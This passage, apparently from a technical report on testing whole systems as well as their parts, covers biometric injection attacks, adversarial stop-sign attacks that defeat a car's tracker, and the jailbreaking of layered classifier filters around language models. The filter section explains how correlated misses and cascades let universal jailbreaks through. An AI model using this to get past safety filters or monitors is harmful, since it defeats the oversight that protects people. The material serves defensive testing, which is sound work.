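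Attack A scores 16 points, which the draft rates as Basic (10 to 19 points). Attack B scores 43, which is High (40 or more). Under Annex A, a product fails if a repeatable attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds. Attack A would therefore make the app fail at both Substantial and High. Attack B would make it fail only at High, and at Substantial the laboratory would treat the weakness as "residual risk".

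A bank that relies on a certificate should therefore ask about attacks that succeeded but didn't count. It should also ask when the test took place because, according to the draft, an attack's rating can change over time. If someone publishes the tools for attack B, later attackers can skip most of the discovery work, which accounts for 25 of the attack's 43 points.

Under the rule, one success reveals a vulnerability and one repetition shows that attackers can exploit it, so a developer can't argue that a 2% attack success rate is good enough. But the draft doesn't call for many attempts with each attack, so testers could easily miss an attack that works once in 50 tries.

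### Testing legitimate users

The laboratory must also carry out at least 300 checks with legitimate users, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack. The false-rejection rate must match the one in the security target, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%, or 45 rejections in 300 checks.

The laboratory can evaluate the injection detector alone or a "full system", which the draft defines as an injection detector plus face comparison. Neither evaluation has to include the document validator or the bank's decision rules.

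The draft also seems to contain a mistake at this boundary. For the full system, it repeats the formula for the detector alone, which counts only legitimate users flagged as injection attacks. Read literally, the formula leaves out legitimate users who pass the detector but fail the face match. The working group will probably correct this, but until then, buyers should check which rejections a laboratory has counted.

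### What the report must contain

The required report identifies the product and its security target, describes the architecture and attack surface, and lists the component versions. It also states which security functions the laboratory did and did not analyse. The laboratory must give the number of attack types, forged samples and volunteers, and explain how it made the samples.

These contents would show a bank, for instance, that the laboratory tested an older version of the liveness detector than the one now in use. But the developer can keep the report private, and a bank may then see only a press release, so it should ask for the full report before signing a contract.

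Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October that Idemia Public Security had blocked every attack in a laboratory's injection test. This made it one of the few face-biometrics companies with confirmed compliance so far.

### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The largest recent public comparison of identity-check components is the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a test facility in Maryland. It had separate tracks for face matching, document validation and liveness detection. For each measure, DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal. DHS published the results under code names, and most of the companies that have since identified themselves did well.

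The face-matching track had 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. DHS measured how often each system failed to find a usable face, rejected a genuine user or accepted an impostor. According to Shufti, one of the participants, DHS used three phone models and documents from two states, and judged each system by its worst result. Ten systems met all the thresholds and five met the goals.

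Even so, three of the systems rejected more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems failed when cropping the portrait from the document, before comparing any faces. This is a boundary failure, because even a good matcher can't make up for a portrait it never receives.

When the impostor was demographically similar to the victim, the median system's false-match rate was 11 times as high, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates. Shufti met the general goals but reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%, twice the 0.01% goal for similar impostors. A fraudster can choose whose documents to steal, so the rate for similar impostors is more relevant to an attack test.

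DHS tested seven document validation systems on genuine and fraudulent documents, but sources disagree about the sample. *Separating Signal from Noise*, published by Microblink, a participant in the test, mentions more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* names only Maryland and California.

Only one system met the security goal, which limited the share of fraudulent documents accepted, and it also met the threshold for genuine documents. Another system rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so a high false-rejection rate does not indicate good security.

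**Liveness detection.** The track included six active systems, which require the user to do something, such as move their head, and 12 passive systems, which only analyse pictures. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that passive systems were much better at accepting genuine users than at stopping attacks. The best passive system rejected under 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the 5% threshold.

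The table shows how many systems in the last two tracks met at least the threshold for each kind of error.

| Type of system | Number tested | Accepted enough genuine users or documents | Stopped enough attacks or fake documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document validator | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Active liveness detector | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive liveness detector | 12 | 8 | 1 |

The liveness track measured presentation attacks. Incode, which took part in the document track, says the goals it met there included resistance to injection attacks. Biometric Update does not mention any measurement of that resistance in its account of the track, so the rally is weak evidence about point 2 in the diagram.

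### No track tested the whole chain

Each track scored one type of component, and no reported result covers a complete check from capture to decision. The test of active liveness detectors came closest because real users went through the whole capture process. The passive detectors received stored samples, according to *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

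Testing components separately lets DHS give every system the same inputs and lets a buyer see which component is weak. But a bank that combined the best system from each track would have no test result for its own pipeline. The department's own science directorate warned of unexpected interactions between subsystems (DHS S&T, 2022).

An experiment on the boundary between capture and liveness detection shows how large such effects can be. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors with 634 volunteers and three phone models under three conditions. In the first, staff guided the volunteers under office lighting and checked the pictures. In the second, volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, as most real services do. In the third, staff guided the volunteers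 in very little light.

The suppliers had set their detectors to reject about 1% of genuine users. With staff guidance and good light, seven of the nine detectors rejected fewer than 3% on every phone. Only four did so with automatic capture, and only one in low light. One detector rejected almost nobody in the staff-guided condition but 21% of genuine users with automatic capture on a Samsung phone. The light was also warmer with automatic capture and nobody helped the volunteers, so the capture app wasn't the only difference. But Howard and colleagues note that tests rarely include the automatic capture step, so a buyer would normally see only the better figure.

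The experiment included no attacks, but these errors can also weaken security. If a service turns away too many customers, its owner may make the liveness detector less strict. Howard and colleagues point out that the detector may then miss more attacks, even in good light. A problem in the capture software would have weakened the defence in the next component, and neither supplier would find this by testing only its own component.

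SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory carried out the experiment above, gives figures for combined systems from an earlier DHS programme in *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). Across 3,024 combinations of liveness detectors, face matchers and document validators, the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and convenience.

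SAIC does not state whether the results for these combinations came from running them or were calculated from separate tests. Calculation seems more likely because there are so many combinations. If so, the figures show how errors add up but can't show new errors that appear when two products exchange data. They may also be wrong if the same users cause errors in several components.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five complete commercial products. Volunteers used their own phones to photograph their documents and faces, then submitted the images to the products. SAIC reports a median acceptance rate of 85%. This is better evidence about honest customers than any component test, but the volunteers weren't trying to deceive the products. The rally did include attacks, but it didn't test complete systems.

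A French certification scheme comes closer to combining the two. Carta explains that since 2021, France's cybersecurity agency has required identity-check services to undergo penetration tests covering presentation attacks, injection attacks and document fraud. Testing the same service against all three is a clear improvement on separate certificates, if the testers also combine the attacks.

Combinations matter because an identity check can fail even when every model in it is correct. Suppose an app sends a short video to the liveness detector and then a separate photo to the face matcher. A fraudster with a stolen driving licence sits in front of the camera for the video, then injects a picture of the licence's owner in place of the photo. The models correctly determine that the licence is genuine, that the video shows a living person, and that the photo matches the licence, so the bank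 opens an account for the fraudster.

Better models would not prevent this attack. The decision software needs provenance data for the video and the photo so it can check that both came from the same camera in the same session. It should also compare the faces in the two. A test of this attack must give the attacker control only after the liveness check, and must count the attack as successful only if the bank opens the account.

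## Driving software: when a fooled detector does not change what the car does

The fraudster in the last example succeeded even though every model in the identity check was correct. The reverse can happen in driving software, where a car may still stop at the line even though an attack makes its detector miss the stop sign in most frames. Running a stop sign breaks traffic law, so the boundaries between the camera and the brakes are compliance-critical. Testers who stop at the detector can badly misjudge them.

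### How a tracker absorbs errors

Many self-driving systems consist of separate modules. A detector draws a box around each object in a camera frame. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame into one record per object, called a track. A planner chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, reports that industry favoured this design because it is easier to debug and lets engineers add fixed safety rules.

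Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, and the tracker is there partly to smooth these out. With the settings that Shen and colleagues used in their own tests, at 20 frames per second, it works like this:

1. The tracker creates a track once the detector has found a sign in four frames. A single false detection therefore has no effect.
2. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where the sign should be and matches the detector's boxes to that prediction.
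3. If the detector misses the sign, the tracker keeps the track and counts the miss. The next detection resets the count to zero.
4. After 40 misses in a row, or two seconds, the tracker deletes the track.
5. The planner starts braking when a tracked sign is as close as the distance the car needs to stop. It works from tracks, so a missed detection matters only if the track disappears.

To remove a sign that the software is already tracking, an attacker must therefore make the detector miss it in 40 consecutive frames. If the detector has a 90% chance of missing the sign in each frame, independently of the others, the chance that it misses the sign in all of 40 given frames is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the chance per frame is 98%, the chance for all 40 is about 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that even a 98% success rate against the detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

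The misses also have to come at the right time. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car that brakes gently needs about 18 metres to stop, and it covers another 22 metres in two seconds. To prevent any braking, the attack has to hide the sign continuously from about 41 metres away. Losing the track later can still be dangerous, because this planner speeds the car back up if the sign disappears during braking.

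### A worked example

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its camera takes 10 frames per second, so the car moves one metre per frame. It needs 15 metres to stop. Its tracker creates a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it after 10 consecutive misses. The sign comes into view 55 metres from the stop line, which leaves 40 frames before the car has to brake.

In attack A, the detector finds the sign at 50, 49 and 48 metres, which is enough to create a track. After that it finds the sign only at 38, 28 and 18 metres. It never misses more than nine times in a row, so the track survives and the car stops at the line.

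In attack B, the detector finds the sign in every frame until the car is 26 metres away and then misses it in the next 10 frames. The tracker deletes the track at 16 metres, and the car drives past the point where it should have braked. Even if the detector then works perfectly, the tracker needs three more frames to create a new track, so the car starts braking at 13 metres and stops two metres past the line.

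| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector misses the sign | 34 of 40 (85%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Longest run of misses | 9 | 10 |
| Track at 15 metres | Exists | Deleted |
| Result | Stops at the line | Stops two metres past the line |

A tester who looked only at the detector would rate attack A as more than three times as successful.

### The stop-sign experiments of 2022 and 2023

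Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks in a driving simulator. Each attack puts a pattern on a stop sign so that a particular detector misses it. The targets were Faster R-CNN, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are now old. They could not reproduce the third attack, so they made the simulated detector miss signs at the rates reported in the original paper. They tested speeds from 10 to 30 mph and, for the first two attacks, also varied the light and weather.

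Only one attack, ShapeShifter, got the car past a stop sign, and only at 10 mph. In one configuration at that speed, it hid the sign in 91% of frames within 10 metres, and the car never stopped. At 20 mph it hid the sign in every frame within 10 metres, yet the car stopped every time. This is because the tracker drops a sign only after 40 misses in a row. At a steady 10 mph, the car covers the last 10 metres in about 45 frames, which is enough for 40 misses, but at 20 mph it covers them in only 22.

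For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs at full size, put them up beside a road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They divided this distance into nine bands and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each band. In the simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates.

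They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with 10 runs at each speed. The attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best one hid it in 71%, but the car never ran a stop sign. The attacks worked well at long range but poorly near the distance at which the car had to brake. For example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected one of the altered signs in 90% of frames.

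Even the 71% overstates the attack's effect. It comes from YOLOv2, which could not detect an ordinary stop sign more than 20 metres away. YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time, averaged over the same nine bands, so the attack added only about five percentage points. As with the mathematics pipeline that Bu and colleagues tested, a result means little unless it is compared with a run that has no attack.

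### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways, first by changing the sign sizes used in training. A program makes an attack pattern by pasting it into many pictures at different sizes and adjusting it until the detector misses the sign. Earlier attackers had spread these sizes evenly, but a camera on a moving car records more frames in which the sign is small. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* has the size *s* = *fL*/*D* in the picture, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is close to size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². The camera therefore records about four times as many frames with the sign near 50 pixels as near 100 pixels, and Wang and colleagues chose their training sizes in these proportions.

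The second change was to train only on the distances that can affect the result. These run from where the detector first finds an ordinary sign down to the car's braking distance. Hiding the sign at closer range has no effect, because the car can no longer stop in time.

| Detector | Frames missed: original attack | Frames missed: redesigned attack | Stop signs run: original attack | Stop signs run: redesigned attack |
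|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71% | 88% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53% | 70% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41% | 62% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car also ran ordinary stop signs, and the 10% result needed an extra adjustment to the attack. On average, the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign rose by about a third, while the share of stop signs the car ran rose from zero to about 70%. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in fewer frames than the original attack on YOLOv2, but it made the car run stop signs far more often.

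The finding that the original attacks had no effect also depends on the car's settings. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLOv5 never succeeded when the car could brake hard. With gentle braking and a tracker that deletes a track after five missed frames, it succeeded in half the runs. A gentle stop from 35 mph takes about 36 metres instead of 20, and the attack is much stronger at that distance. An update that makes braking more comfortable could therefore allow a previously ineffective attack to succeed without any change to the detector.

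The finding does not extend to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues also tested a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. The original version, which its designers had not adapted to the car, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%.

The method may also understate the danger of all these attacks. The simulator deleted detections at random, frame by frame, but real errors probably cluster, because a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next, which is almost identical. Clustered misses are more likely to form the long runs that delete a track. The number of trials was also small, so an attack that failed 10 times out of 10 could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%.

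*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. This makes signs harder to hide, because the attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could first detect the sign. The same memory may make it easier to get the system to report a sign that doesn't exist, because one brief success could be enough.

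### Small errors that add up

A tracker filters out errors that come and go, but it can pass on errors that look like real movement. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a printed pattern for the body of a car. As another car drives past, its camera's angle to the pattern changes, and the detector places the patterned car further from its true position in each frame. The average error was 12 centimetres in the first frame, 29 in the second and 52 in the third. To the rest of the software, this drift looks like a car starting to cut in.

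In tests on recorded street scenes, the error led to hard braking in 55% of cases with one set of downstream modules and 62% with another. This effect depended largely on the error growing steadily. In one comparison, Ju and colleagues removed the part of the design that makes the error grow evenly. The error in the third frame fell by only a quarter, from 68 to 51 centimetres, but hard braking with the first set of modules fell from 58% to 27% of cases.

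The highest success rate, 87.5%, is weaker evidence because it comes from only eight scenes, the same ones Ju and colleagues used to design the pattern. The patterns also hardly worked on detectors other than the one they were made for, so an attacker would need to know which detector a car uses.

Ju and colleagues deliberately kept the patterned car detectable, with roughly the right size and confidence score. A test that only counts missed objects would therefore show almost nothing wrong with the detector, even in runs where the self-driving car braked hard for no reason.

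A tracker can also fail to filter out false detections when there are many of them. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, altered simulated camera images so that the detector reported many objects that weren't there. With YOLOv3 as the detector, four trackers' scores fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, where 100% is perfect tracking. With YOLOv4, they fell to about 26%.

A simpler version of the attack, which added the same pattern to every frame, did less damage. Many of its false objects were "birds" or "chairs", which vehicle-tracking software often filters out. Wu and colleagues showed that errors can pass from the detector to the tracker, but they didn't measure what the car did, so their experiment doesn't show how many of those errors would affect braking.

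### Models without a separate tracker

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, with no separate tracker whose settings an engineer can inspect. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They disturbed only the camera images. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each incident. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies it by 0.6.

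An attacker can blur a camera's picture by aiming sound waves at its stabiliser. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When they blurred only every 11th frame, about twice a second, Transfuser still fell to 36, the equivalent of two collisions with other vehicles. Interfuser scored 70 in the same test, and Sahu and colleagues credit its separate safety controller with limiting the damage. By comparison, the tracker in the 2022 study would have kept tracking a stop sign that disappeared in one frame out of 11.

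The results show that occasional disturbances can cause crashes, but they don't give a reliable crash rate. All the runs used one 1.1-kilometre route, where one or two incidents change the score a lot. With one type of electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth frame was disturbed, but 22 when only every 11th was. Without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and it scored higher than that in three of its 18 attacked runs.

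An attack on an end-to-end model can also use a physical object. In *Off the Rails*, a 2026 study of printed patches, the DiffusionDrive model came dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases under attack, up from 4.9%.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used real hardware. On their small robot cars, a neural network picks a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller steers towards it. They attacked several boundaries, with 10 trials for each attack, and measured the change in the steering command:

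| Where the attack entered | What it did | Average change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Between the network and the controller | Replaced the network's output | 0.72 |
| Between the camera and the network | Altered pixels to mislead the network | 0.42 |
| In front of the camera | Projected false lane lines onto the road | 0.27 |
| Between the camera and the network | Delayed or dropped frames | Under 0.1 |

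The most effective attack did not change what the network did, so testing the network alone could not have revealed it. However, Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The cars moved at only one to two metres per second, and a delayed frame matters much more at motorway speed. The pixel attack cut the frame rate by 69%, but mainly because the car's processor had to calculate the attack.

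### Measuring both ends

Testers should measure an attack's success both at the component and at the output of the whole system. Only a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed included a test of the whole system, and only 7% of the work on camera-based object detection did. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 search results and ended up with 21 papers on attacks that cause a whole vehicle to fail. They point out that two safety standards, ANSI/UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, already emphasise the connection between model errors and system failures.

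For a driving system, the output test should be closed-loop, meaning that each decision moves the car and so changes what the camera records next. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed recording and its mistakes have no consequences. The two tests can rank models differently. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes several ways of retraining DiffusionDrive on dangerous scenes. One gave the lowest collision rate in an open-loop test, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, slightly worse than the original model's 37.5%. Another did less well in the open-loop test but cut the closed-loop collision rate to 19.2%.

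Closed-loop results can also be misleading. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which covers driving models that combine vision, language and action, notes that attacking a car that is already driving badly can hide one failure while causing another. Counting each kind of incident separately, with and without the attack, makes this easier to spot.

If an attack fools the detector but the car still behaves correctly, the tester should find out which component stopped the error from affecting the car, and under what settings. In the stop-sign tests, these would include the car's speed, its braking and the number of missed frames after which the tracker deletes a track. A change to any of these is a reason to repeat the test. The tester should also try to get past that component, as Wang and colleagues did when they concentrated their attack on the distances before the braking point.

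If an attack fails even against the detector, the boundary may still be unsafe. The attack may have been poor, or the test may have counted the wrong kind of error, such as missed objects when the danger was a misplaced one. The attacker may also be able to change the data after it leaves the detector, and components that each pass their own tests can still combine into an insecure system. A better way to choose attacks is to start with the harmful action, such as driving past a stop line, and work upstream to find which errors, in which frames, would cause it.

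## Filters before and after a language model

The tracker in a self-driving car absorbs some attacks as a side effect of its main job, but AI companies also build components only to stop attacks. They usually put one filter before a language model and another after it to keep users from getting help with tasks such as making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an attack that gets such help anyway, and a universal jailbreak works for most questions in a field. Article 55 of the AI Act can make the boundaries on both sides of the most powerful general-purpose models compliance-critical.

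Each filter is a classifier, a model that gives a text a score, here from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, set out the rule for a pipeline of this kind. If *q* is the user's query and *r* is the main model's response, the pipeline releases *r* only if

score(*q*) < input threshold **and** score(*r*) < output threshold.

If the filter before the model blocks the prompt, or the filter after it blocks the response, the user gets an empty reply or a refusal. A harmful response therefore reaches the user only if both filters miss the attack, but either filter can turn away a legitimate user by mistake.

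*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first filters of this type. The output filter scored each response continuously as the model wrote it, so it could stop a response partway through. During testing, an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged a text. This made one attack seem to defeat the whole system, although the filter had worked correctly.

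### What a threshold trades

Suppose a developer tries an output filter on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful responses released | Harmless responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 of 100 (2%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| 0.5 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| 0.8 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) |

Lowering the threshold stops more attacks and also blocks more legitimate users. Only a better filter can improve both figures at once.

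Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with very strict thresholds, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For an improved version, they tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false rejections. One limit allowed at most a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate on a set of longer chatbot conversations. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

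A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-rejection rate at the same threshold. McKenzie and colleagues therefore set every pipeline they compared to refuse 15% of harmless queries. System cards, the reports companies publish about new models, don't always allow such a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. These results don't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or only stricter.

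Companies sometimes accept more false rejections at launch. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended and sometimes to block legitimate security work (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner. In its apps, a less capable model answers requests flagged by the new filters, so a false rejection inconveniences the user less. For a later model, Anthropic announced that its filters would trigger 85% less often, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on the system card. Without the corresponding miss rates, we can't tell from that figure whether the filters improved or Anthropic loosened them.

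### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Developers call the use of several protections "defence in depth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the common comparison with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the protections have different weaknesses.

Suppose a pipeline has three controls, such as an input filter, the main model's own training to refuse, and an output filter. Each misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the events that an attack gets past the first, second and third control. The chance that it gets past all three is

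P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

P(*B* given *A*) is the second control's miss rate among the attacks that the first one missed. Testing the second control separately measures P(*B*), its miss rate among all attacks. The two rates are equal only if the controls' misses are statistically independent.

Suppose three controls each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first control. If misses are independent, the second control misses 10 of those 100 and the third misses one of those 10, so 0.1% of attacks succeed. If all three controls miss the same 100 attacks, the second and third add no protection and 10% of attacks succeed. The success rate can't exceed 10%, because every successful attack must get past the first control, but it can be below 0.1% if the controls tend to miss different attacks.

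Misses can coincide even if the controls have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks are hard and 900 are easy, and each control misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the easy ones. Each control still misses 10% of all attacks (82 hard and 18 easy). Even if the misses are independent within each group, about 55 of the hard attacks get past all three controls (100 × 0.82³). The attack success rate is then about 5.5%, or 55 times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the three miss rates.

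Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson on programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, says more generally that backup protections are not independent if the failure of one makes the failure of another more likely.

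In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often controls that check an agent's actions before it carries them out miss the same actions. The test set contained 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 59 of them (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions, but both missed 29. The second judge therefore missed 49% of the actions that the first had missed, almost five times its overall miss rate.

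Yang also paired one of these judges with 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, more than either judge. Together, the rules and the judge missed only seven, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. Replacing the rules with the second judge would have quadrupled the number of dangerous actions that got through, even though the second judge missed fewer than the rules on its own.

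Using models from different companies helped little because their misses also overlapped. Rules aren't a general solution either, since they missed 53% of the dangerous actions on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks they weren't written for. None of Yang's tests involved an attacker who adapted to the controls, and such an attacker would look for actions that all the controls miss.

### Measuring the overlap

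To find out how often the controls miss the same attacks, a tester has to run every attack through every control and record each result separately. In normal operation, the output filter never receives a response to a query that the input filter has blocked, so the tester needs a mode in which the filters record their decisions without blocking anything.

Adding the controls one at a time takes less work. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of their testers' prompts. About 14% succeeded against the main model alone, 2% with an input filter, and 0.5% with both an input and an output filter. The input filter therefore let through about one in seven of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output filter let through about a quarter of those. The formula requires these conditional rates. They do not show how much the two filters overlap, because that would also require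 a run with only the output filter.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn against confusing three measurements:

- whether attackers can get the same harmful task past each control, using a different prompt for each
- whether the same prompt gets past several controls
- how often an attack on the assembled pipeline succeeds.

They measured all three on older, small language models with up to seven safeguards. They attacked each safeguard separately and predicted from the results that 47% of harmful tasks would succeed against a pipeline of six, but 57% succeeded when they attacked the assembled pipeline. The prediction for false rejections was also too low. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, but the assembled pipeline refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Some safeguards change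 the prompt or the way the model generates its response, so later components receive different data than they did when tested alone.

The experiment also shows why a tester needs a run without any safeguards. Two of the filters blocked none of the 800 shared prompts, and without that run, their identical results could be mistaken for complete overlap.

Overlap also depends on the attack. McKenzie and colleagues found that, on one dataset, the best standard attack against a filtered pipeline had a 0% success rate, while an attack designed for that pipeline had a 71% success rate.

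### When one filter decides what another checks

Running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive, so many developers use a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that a cascade can keep most of the expensive filter's performance at little more than the cheap filter's cost.

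A cascade reverses the two-filter rule. An attack gets through if either stage misses it, while a false rejection requires a mistake by both. Fewer attacks get through when the stages' misses overlap. If each stage misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19% when the misses are independent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and 10% when both stages miss the same attacks.

Developers give the first stage of a filter cascade a low threshold for sending traffic to the second. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic cascade whose first stage sent on about 10% of traffic. Testers should measure the first stage's misses separately, because the second stage never receives those cases.

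### How developers test their filters

For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and could earn up to $15,000 per report. To succeed, an attack had to get answers to ten set questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine contained answers to more than six questions.

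That result comes from the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The improved version, which used 23.7% more compute, underwent only automated tests. The 2025 paper therefore does not show that filters with a tolerable false-rejection rate could withstand skilled human attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in a later post that a bug bounty on the first-generation filters had produced one universal jailbreak.

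Cunningham and colleagues measured resistance, refusals and cost for each of four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
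| One filter that reads query and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two such filters | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text. On recorded attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate filter agreed less than the scores of two separate filters. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters. This fits Yang's finding that different kinds of control overlap less.

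The savings in computing are large and clear, but the ranking of the designs by resistance to jailbreaks is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one could partly be luck. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third design, the cascade of two filters, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

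OpenAI hired four outside firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra and told them which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users would not know. A jailbreak counted only if it produced forbidden help and left the model capable enough to be useful, and the firms found none. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks, and the company then added countermeasures. One part of this work took about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a single AI chip), counting only the model under attack.

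OpenAI also trained the model's refusals separately from its filters "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is sensible, but Yang's judges from different companies still missed many of the same things, so separate training alone is weak evidence that safeguards are independent.

A test's result can depend as much on how success is defined as on the attacker's effort. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 required a single prompt to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. An attacker who used a different prompt for each question would not qualify for the main prize but might still get all five answers.

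## EchoLeak: one email and the chain of controls in Microsoft 365 Copilot

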